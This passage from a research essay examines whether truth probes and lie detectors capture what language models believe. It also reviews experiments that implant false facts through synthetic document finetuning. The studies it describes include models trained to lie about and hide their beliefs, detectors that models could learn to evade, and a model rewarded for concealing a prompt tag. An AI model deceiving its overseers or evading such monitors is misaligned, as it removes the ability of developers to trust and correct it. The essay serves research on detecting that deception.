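A score of 95% therefore doesn't distinguish a consensus probe from a truth probe that makes random errors 5% of the time. The five disputed statements would distinguish them, because such a truth probe would get all five wrong only about 3 times in 10 million. But researchers usually get their labels from experts or reference works, and when scored against those labels, the consensus probe looks perfect and even an error-free truth probe looks worse.

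The same thing could happen at the weather station whose thermometer reads two degrees high. Suppose researchers test a probe on the statement "It is warmer than 10 °C outside" at 100 hours. The log is wrong about this statement only when the air is between 8 °C and 10 °C. If the air is in that range for five of the 100 hours, a probe that detects the thermometer's reading scores 95% when the labels come from the true temperature and 100% when they come from the log.

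An honesty probe should detect what the model believes, whether or not it is true, so correct labels would still leave a problem. A model that has learned only the experts' view will share their five mistakes, and a perfect honesty probe would get those five statements wrong. To tell whether a probe detects the model's beliefs or the expert consensus, researchers need statements on which the model disagrees with the experts.

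Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, created something like this by training copies of one model on four different accounts of why people use AI chatbots. Each copy was trained on 12,358 invented documents. Depending on the copy, the main motive in these documents was to help others, to exploit others, to advance oneself legitimately or simply to finish a task. The researchers had already fitted a truth direction to the original model, using facts about cities and Spanish translations. In each copy, the account it was trained on scored as truer along this direction than the other three.

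At most one of the four accounts can be right about the main motive, so the probe was tracking what each copy had learned, as a belief probe should. But training had also made those claims more likely as text, so a probe that detected likelihood would give the same result. The pattern held when Kumar and colleagues negated the claims, but this doesn't rule out likelihood, because negating a claim that the documents keep repeating produces unlikely text.

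### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

A high score on settled facts is not enough to show that an internal state is a belief, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that the state should also meet. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | Probe score on settled facts |
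| Coherence | Negations get opposite values, and rephrasings get the same value | Probe scores on logically related statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding the state works across subjects | Probe score on new subjects |
| Use | The model's output depends on the state as it would on a belief | Changing the state and observing the output |

They require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we start by assuming the person is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. This is a reasonable starting point, but it provides no check on less obvious questions, such as whether a particular economic theory is correct, where we might most want to know what a model believes.

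Probe scores can provide evidence for accuracy, coherence and uniformity on the statements tested, but they can't establish that the network uses what the probe detects. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this point for a common type of network. If the network's output treats two groups of inputs differently, some layer must separate them with a flat boundary. But a layer can also separate two groups that the output treats the same, because a later layer can multiply the difference by zero. A probe could therefore detect a distinction that the network later discards.

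One way to test whether a model uses its internal representation of truth is to ask it whether "Paris is in France" is true, push its internal activity towards "false", and see whether it becomes less likely to answer "True". Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to affect more than a model's answers about what is true. For example, pushing the model's representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" should make it less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain. Such tests are hard to design in general, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief to produce different outputs.

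Ying and colleagues tested whether a small Llama model uses directions that detect truth to answer 1,024 factual questions. Steering the model along directions specific to one kind of truth multiplied the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 1.05 on average. Steering along a direction that detected truth across all their datasets multiplied the odds by about 0.93, making the answers slightly worse. Both effects are small, and these results are weak evidence that the model relies on any general representation of truth.

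### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The same study is the most systematic test of uniformity so far. Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. A probe that detected something as narrow as "verifiable in an encyclopedia" would probably not work for logic and ethics, so this result counts against some rival explanations. It doesn't count against the explanation that the probes detect consensus, because people broadly agree about all five kinds of statement.

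The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed relevant expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, which is correct only if the model still believed its original answer. Someone who changes their mind after hearing from a mathematician with a PhD isn't lying, so some of the probes' apparent failures may be labeling errors.

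The other kind, expectation-inverted lies, came after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers counted true statements as lies here, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score 0, and one that perfectly detected whether the statement fitted the request would score 1. The probes' score of 0.55 suggests that they did neither cleanly. A probe trained on this dataset scored only about 0.28 on ordinary truths, as we would expect if it had partly learned to treat true statements as lies.

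Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. However, the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth, because in the expectation-inverted data it has to classify true statements the way it classifies falsehoods elsewhere.

A single direction can also work across all domains without the model having a single notion of truth. Suppose a model's activity on factual statements differs only along one axis, +1 for true and −1 for false, while its activity on sycophantic answers differs only along another, +1 for honest and −1 for dishonest. A probe trained on factual statements would learn the direction (1, 0) and score 0.5 on sycophancy. The direction (1, 1) would work on both, although it is the sum of two unrelated signals. Ying and colleagues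 suggest that their general direction may be such a combination, which would explain why it detects truth but doesn't steer the model well.

### What the character believes and what the model believes

When a model role-plays, a probe could also track what the character would believe instead of what is true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the direction for false claims that a historical character would endorse was nearly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). The study used 15 characters and 120 statements of each type per character.

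The result is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with 8,192 dimensions, like the one inside this model, typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine is a mediocre predictor of whether one truth probe will work on another's data (R² = 0.56). A version that gives more weight to directions in which the activity varies a lot was a nearly perfect predictor (R² = 0.98). Two probes can therefore have an ordinary cosine near zero and still overlap in those high-variance directions.

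The probe's scores were scaled so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After researchers fine-tuned the model to answer in character, falsehoods that the character would have believed scored 0.43. Fine-tuning had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 in the original model. The probe may be partly detecting plausibility, since "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" sounds more plausible than a typical false test sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the probe might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

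They also checked the probe against behaviour by challenging the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Rise in probe score of false claims | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The 0.28 figure is for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. The lightest training generally changes the model least on both measures, but which of the other two changes it more depends on the measure. For individual claims, the correlation between probe score and whether the model defended the claim was only 0.21.

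This study separates truth from what people believed in earlier eras, but not from present-day opinion, because the researchers used present-day knowledge to label the statements.

### Probes that detect obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the false answers always followed a prompt describing the character, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the prompt. The researchers then put both the true and the false answers after the character prompt.

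They also built three tests in which the true answer conflicts with something that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a rule that rewards wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt says, for example, that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

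The table shows AUROC for four of the older probes and a new one, all on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
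| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means that the probe ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one about 97% of the time, whereas a probe that detected nothing would do so about half the time. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception scored 0 on the test of the character's belief. Probes like these might rate a lie as honest if the model was following instructions to lie.

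The new probe's training data included simple facts and questions where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. The researchers designed this data to remove the likelihood and compliance confounds, so the probe's perfect scores on both are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with character prompts is better evidence, because it had not trained on such characters. There are probably other confounds that nobody has identified. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

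Von Klinski and colleagues also could not separate truth from consensus. They discarded every question on which the ordinary assistant's answer differed from the accepted one, so the true answer, the consensus answer and the model's usual answer were always the same.

### Lies that come from training

In most of these experiments, researchers prompted the model to lie or play a part. Developers worry more about models that have learned during training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers who train models to make false statements often don't know whether the models are lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the words without representing them as false.

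They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they said. One model reasoned that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked. This belief meets the condition of use better than most because it affected a task unrelated to the questioning.

On ordinary models prompted to lie, two activation probes and a method based on output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. On the models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

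This selection is hard to avoid because researchers can only test detectors on lies they can verify, which requires another way to find out what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one tool among several in an audit, but can't support claims such as "there is a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has a hidden goal". Training a model against a probe would weaken such claims further, because the model could learn to avoid detection without becoming more honest.

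AI companies run their own honesty tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, has sections on factual hallucinations, false premises and MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The card covers white-box methods, which examine the model's internals, in a separate section. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research organisation FAR.AI calls for companies to be more open about how they detect deception.

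### How the three views interpret a good score

Realists can find support in the results of von Klinski and colleagues. The new probe was tested on the same model as the older ones, and it ranked answers almost perfectly in cases where several of them failed. The relevant information was therefore already in the model, and the older probes had failed to separate it from something else. On the realist view, a score that stays high as researchers remove one confound after another is good evidence that the probe has found the model's representation of the facts.

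Instrumentalists would expect the same score from a feature that represents what reliable writers say, which should be at least as useful for predicting text. The studies of factual statements don't show whether a probe detects truth or informed opinion, because the two agree on nearly all of the test items. A probe for informed opinion could still catch a model that denies well-known facts, but it would miss a lie about something only the model has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

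The structural view fits the finding that models have several overlapping truth directions, some broader than others. If that view is correct, a probe's good score supports conclusions only about cases that resemble the test. The weighted cosine predicts very well where a probe will work, but calculating it requires training a second probe on the new kind of case, so researchers would already need labels for the cases they were worried about.

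Mathematics might offer a way to separate truth from consensus, because a computer-checked proof can show that a claim is false even if every expert accepted it. Researchers could look for such claims in the papers a model trained on, and probe a version of the model trained before the refutation. If the model was capable of finding the error and the probe gave the claim a low score, consensus would be a poor explanation for that score. A high score would be harder to interpret, since the model might never have checked the claim.

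## Detecting useful falsehoods

A truth probe is likely to miss a useful falsehood because the model relies on the false claim and represents it as true. Useful falsehoods have at least four sources: simplification, errors in the training data, training for an evaluator's approval, and differences in how serious mistakes are. Each needs a different test.

### Simplifications that help

The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. For one mole of gas with volume V at temperature T,

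pressure = RT / V

where R is a constant. Real molecules do take up space and attract each other, and the van der Waals equation allows for this with two more constants:

pressure = RT / (V − b) − a / V²

For carbon dioxide at 300 K, the two equations give:

| Volume of one mole | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | 40.0 bar | 25% |

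A model trained only on gases near atmospheric pressure would lose almost no accuracy by using the ideal gas law, and would have two fewer numbers to learn.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls assumptions like these "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they contribute to scientific understanding. According to *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, models reveal real regularities, but many of these show up only under idealising assumptions. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that even the fundamental laws of physics are false of most real situations, because they describe what happens when a single cause acts alone. Elgin's critics reply that the false parts of an idealisation are merely convenient and any understanding comes from the true parts.

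An idealisation works only within some range of conditions, so testing it outside that range can expose it. Compressing a gas, for example, would expose the errors of the ideal gas law. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, describe a program that solves physics problems with Newton's laws. It is right about a falling apple and wrong about the mass of an apple near the speed of light, but it runs as designed in both cases, so looking for a malfunction would not reveal the error. For neural networks, the changed condition can be a new task, as in the inductive bias probe.

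### Errors from the record and from the grader

Sperber (2009) points out in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, a commentary on McKay and Dennett, that people get most of their beliefs, including most of their false ones, from other people. He thinks these errors usually come from limitations of the mechanisms that produce beliefs, not from malfunctions. Language models depend on communication even more than people do, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training mostly fails to filter out errors that follow a consistent rule.

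A second thermometer would reveal the constant error in the weather station's log, unless someone had calibrated it against the first one.

Answers that a model gives to please an evaluator are different because they may not reflect its world model. Suppose a grader rewards the answer "22 degrees" when the air is at 18. We could ask the model how long an ice cube would last outside, a question on which the grader has no preferred answer. If the reply fits 18 degrees rather than 22, the model probably gave the earlier answer to please the grader. Cooney and colleagues' model contradicted itself in a similar way when it denied knowing a user's gender but used feminine forms in her translations.

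If the reply about the ice cube is consistent with 22 degrees, the false figure may have become part of the model's representation of the world. It would then be a useful falsehood in the strict sense, and we would again need a thermometer to detect it.

### When one mistake costs more than another

A fruit grower can run heaters overnight to protect a crop from frost. Running them on a mild night wastes 1 unit of money, and leaving them off on a frosty night loses 100. If p is the chance of frost, the expected costs of a mistake are

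heaters on: 1 × (1 − p)

heaters off: 100 × p

Running the heaters is the better choice when 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/101, just under 1%. A grower with perfectly accurate beliefs should therefore run them when the chance of frost is 2%, even though 49 out of 50 such nights will be mild.

Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, applies this reasoning to evolution. If missing a snake was far more harmful than jumping at a stick, selection should have favoured ancestors who jumped at sticks. As in the grower's example, the bias can be in the decision instead of the belief, so evolution need not have given us false beliefs about snakes. McKay and Dennett also make this distinction and don't count a cautious "action policy" as a misbelief.

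Now imagine a second grower who runs the heaters only when she thinks frost is more likely than not. She makes exactly the same choices as the first if

believed odds of frost = 100 × true odds

We can't tell which grower has the false beliefs from how they use their heaters, but we can by offering each an even-money bet on frost. If the true chance of frost is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. The second grower believes they are 100 to 19, a probability of 84%, so she bets on frost and loses an average of 0.9 units for every unit she stakes. The first grower declines the bet. A new question about the same state, with different costs, therefore exposes a biased belief.

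Her bias would also stop helping if she learned to weigh costs properly. With her beliefs still inflated, she would run the heaters whenever the true chance of frost was above about 1 in 10,000.

Developers sometimes create this situation on purpose, by training a classifier with a loss that counts missed cases more heavily. If frost counts 100 times as much, the output that minimises the expected cross-entropy loss is

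output = 100p / (100p + 1 − p)

When p is 5%, this is 84%, the same as the second grower's belief. But the network could estimate p accurately and add log 100, or about 4.6, to the log-odds in its last step. A probe wouldn't settle whether the network does this, because the probe could learn to subtract 4.6 itself. A more informative test would be to check whether the network's other outputs also treat frost as too likely.

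McKay and Dennett count a false belief as adaptive misbelief only if it is beneficial in itself, not a by-product of something else. Some car mirrors make objects look farther away than they are, but they don't qualify as a model of adaptive misbelief because the distortion is a by-product of a wider view. An alarm clock that set itself ten minutes ahead would come closer, as long as its owner didn't know. Of the candidates they survey in people, only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of oneself, meet their criteria. Millikan (2010) questions even those. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett report that some commentators saw no convincing evidence of adaptive misbelief, while others thought it was obvious and widespread.

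I expect biased beliefs to help a network mainly when it can't adjust its decisions in any other way. If it can, an accurate estimate works at least as well, and it still works when the penalties for errors change.

### Which test exposes which falsehood

| Source of the falsehood | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Molecules don't attract each other | Changed conditions or an intervention, such as compressing the gas |
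| Errors in the training data | The air is as warm as the log indicates | An independent measurement |
| An evaluator's approval | "It is 22 degrees outside" | Contradictions with the model's other answers or actions |
| Unequal costs | Frost is likely tonight | A new question about the same state, with different costs |

The tests overlap, because an independent measurement would expose any of these falsehoods if someone knew what to measure. The other tests are most useful when nobody knows this.

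Testers should compare a model's answers themselves instead of relying on the model to notice a conflict. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers gave models false beliefs about what the user had asked for. A model that believed the user wanted only French read an English warning as if it were French. Another, which believed the user had forbidden haiku, read a "not" into the warning that wasn't there. Naming the true request restored the right output, but in its reasoning the model still treated the correction as the user changing their mind.

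### Two worlds with the same training data

Some falsehoods leave no internal mark. Suppose two weather stations have identical logs, but only the first has an accurate thermometer. The second station's thermometer reads two degrees high, and the air there is always two degrees cooler than at the first. If engineers train a network on each log, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the two networks will be identical. If both represent the logged figure as the air temperature, only the second network is wrong, but no probe could tell them apart.

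The same argument applies to any falsehood that meets three conditions:

1. It is coherent with everything else in the training data.
2. The evaluator believes it too.
3. Training never penalises a prediction for relying on it.

Under these conditions, training would have gone exactly the same way if the claim had been true, so only evidence from outside training can reveal the error.

If one of the conditions fails, the network may contain an internal mark of the falsehood. Suppose the log also records that the pond freezes at a reading of 2 °C, and the network was trained on physics textbooks that give the freezing point of water as 0 °C. Representing the thermometer as faulty would explain the discrepancy, but so would representing it as hanging somewhere warmer than the pond. The contradiction therefore doesn't guarantee that the network marks the readings as false.

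### Planting false facts in a language model

Researchers can study how a model learns a falsehood by deliberately teaching it one. The main method is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume a false claim, and researchers train another model to predict them. The claim is a useful falsehood because relying on it lowers the training loss.

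Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each run used 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared it with two other methods, writing a persuasive system prompt and directly editing the weights that link a subject to a fact. They then tested the depth of belief in three ways:

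- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked for smart-oven code, for safety advice for a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the claim survive a challenge? They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
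- **Internal representation.** Do probes classify the claim as true?

Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Claims introduced through synthetic documents usually passed both tests. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on these beliefs in a reasoning model.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, in both prompted models and models trained on documents. Such a result is weak evidence that a model deeply believes a claim, because the prompted models abandoned the claims under pressure.

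The researchers also tried a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes on all but one of the topics to separate true from false statements, including the implanted ones. They then tested each probe on the topic they had left out. The results depended heavily on how plausible the false fact was:

| Type of false fact | Example | Did it pass as true on the stricter probe? |
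|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Yes, in every case |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | In three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | No |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | No |

Plausibility mattered in the behavioural tests too. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model gave the false option in multiple-choice questions was a good predictor of how well a fact would take hold (R² of about 0.6 on most tests). The model's own plausibility ratings were a weaker predictor.

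Consistency between documents mattered much more than the apparent credibility of the invented sources, which made little difference. This is worrying for anyone who hopes a model will discount a falsehood because its source is doubtful.

### Knowing a claim and using it

Later work has found that implanted facts often affect a model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour in tasks. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research report that their models could recall implanted information when asked, but often did not use it in the tasks it was meant to affect. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitude a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour in downstream tasks.

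This may depend on how the training presents the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the use of the fact elsewhere. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues trained models on questions that required combining a new fact with old knowledge (*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, 2026). For example, a model might learn that McDonald's has a new chief executive, then be asked for the slogan of the company this person runs. The table compares this method with AlphaEdit, the direct editing method that Slocum and colleagues used. The figures are for Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning.

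| | Rephrased direct questions | Questions that need the fact as a step |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63% | 4% |
| Training on multi-step questions | 99% | 94% |

A model can repeat a claim without having built it into its world model. A direct question can't show whether it has, so someone looking for useful falsehoods should test the model on the claim's consequences.

Independent evidence can also override a weakly implanted claim. *CRANE* (2026) put a new fact in the prompt of models that read text and images. When the image contradicted the fact, the models typically acknowledged the fact in their reasoning but then followed the image. On Qwen2.5-VL, a score for using the new fact fell from 23.7% to 6.1%.

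### Traces of training and traces of falsehood

The stricter probe's success on the less plausible facts doesn't prove that the model represented them as false. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and suggest that the probe was partly detecting this. After simpler training without the ordinary web pages, some models could name the topic of their recent training. But they named it about as often when asked for something true they had been taught as when asked for something false, so they seem to have been responding to the topic's prominence rather than the claim's falsehood.

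*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) makes such traces easier to see by comparing a model's activity before and after training. The differences on the first few words of unrelated text were enough to reveal the topic of the training. For a model trained on false baking advice, they pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI agent with access to these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the training, and it reveals only that the model was trained on baking, not whether the advice was false.

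A more general sign would be that the model separates true statements from false ones less clearly. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* measured the gap between a probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on any one of three false facts, and hardly changed after training on ordinary conversations. But it also shrank to 0.75 after training on correct maths problems, so a smaller gap isn't a reliable sign of falsehood.

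Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for a sign of disbelief in the middle of the network. They estimated which words the model's internal activity was pushing it towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. After the model was trained on documents about a particular false fact, they no longer appeared for that fact, but still did for other false facts.

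This is good evidence that the training stopped the model from rejecting one claim without making it accept false claims in general. It doesn't show that the model had evaluated the claim and accepted it, since a model that never evaluated whether the claim was true would give the same reading.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model to believe whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model was tested on simple questions about facts it had not seen in training. It acted on the tagged claim without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs implanted by training on each fact separately, and most of the egregious facts were still hard to implant. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning the tag,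 but they warn that this may have taught it to conceal the source without believing the claim more deeply.

All of these experiments are easier than the real problem in that the researchers knew which claims were false and, in most cases, the model had already learned the truth. A falsehood in the pretraining data from the start would have no earlier belief to compete with, and researchers would have no earlier version of the model for comparison.

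### Which falsehoods should fade

Realists expect most useful falsehoods to fade as training becomes broader, because each new subject is another chance for a false claim to cause a bad prediction. Their view is supported by the finding that egregious false facts are harder to implant. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of a model's training data on orbits, tides and falling objects, whereas hardly anything depends on whether a golfer turned down a contract. Size alone may not help, though, since Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that implanting works better in larger models.

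Instrumentalists expect a falsehood to persist wherever it improves prediction, and the golfer example supports this view. Further training would penalise the false claim only if some document depended on the true one. Researchers could test the two views against each other by implanting many false facts that start out equally plausible but differ in how many other facts depend on them, and then continuing to train the model on broad, ordinary text that never mentions them. Both views predict that the well-connected falsehoods will fade first, but they disagree about how many of the falsehoods that matter are well connected.

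Structural realists ask which relations a falsehood preserves. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned the false baking advice, its probe score for the advice rose by 0.38, but the scores for related claims barely changed, so the structure relating them stayed mostly intact. Training on the claim that the answers to sums depend on where you are disrupted the structure more, raising the scores of related false claims by 0.16 and lowering those of their negations by 0.26.

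The ideal gas law shows why this question is useful in practice. In the half-litre container, the law gets the pressure wrong by 25%. But in both the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, pressure rises linearly with temperature at a fixed volume. For 10 degrees of warming, the ideal gas law predicts a rise of 1.66 bar and the van der Waals equation predicts 1.82. A model that had learned the ideal gas law could therefore be adequate for an engineer who needs only the change in pressure, but not for one who needs to know whether the container will burst.
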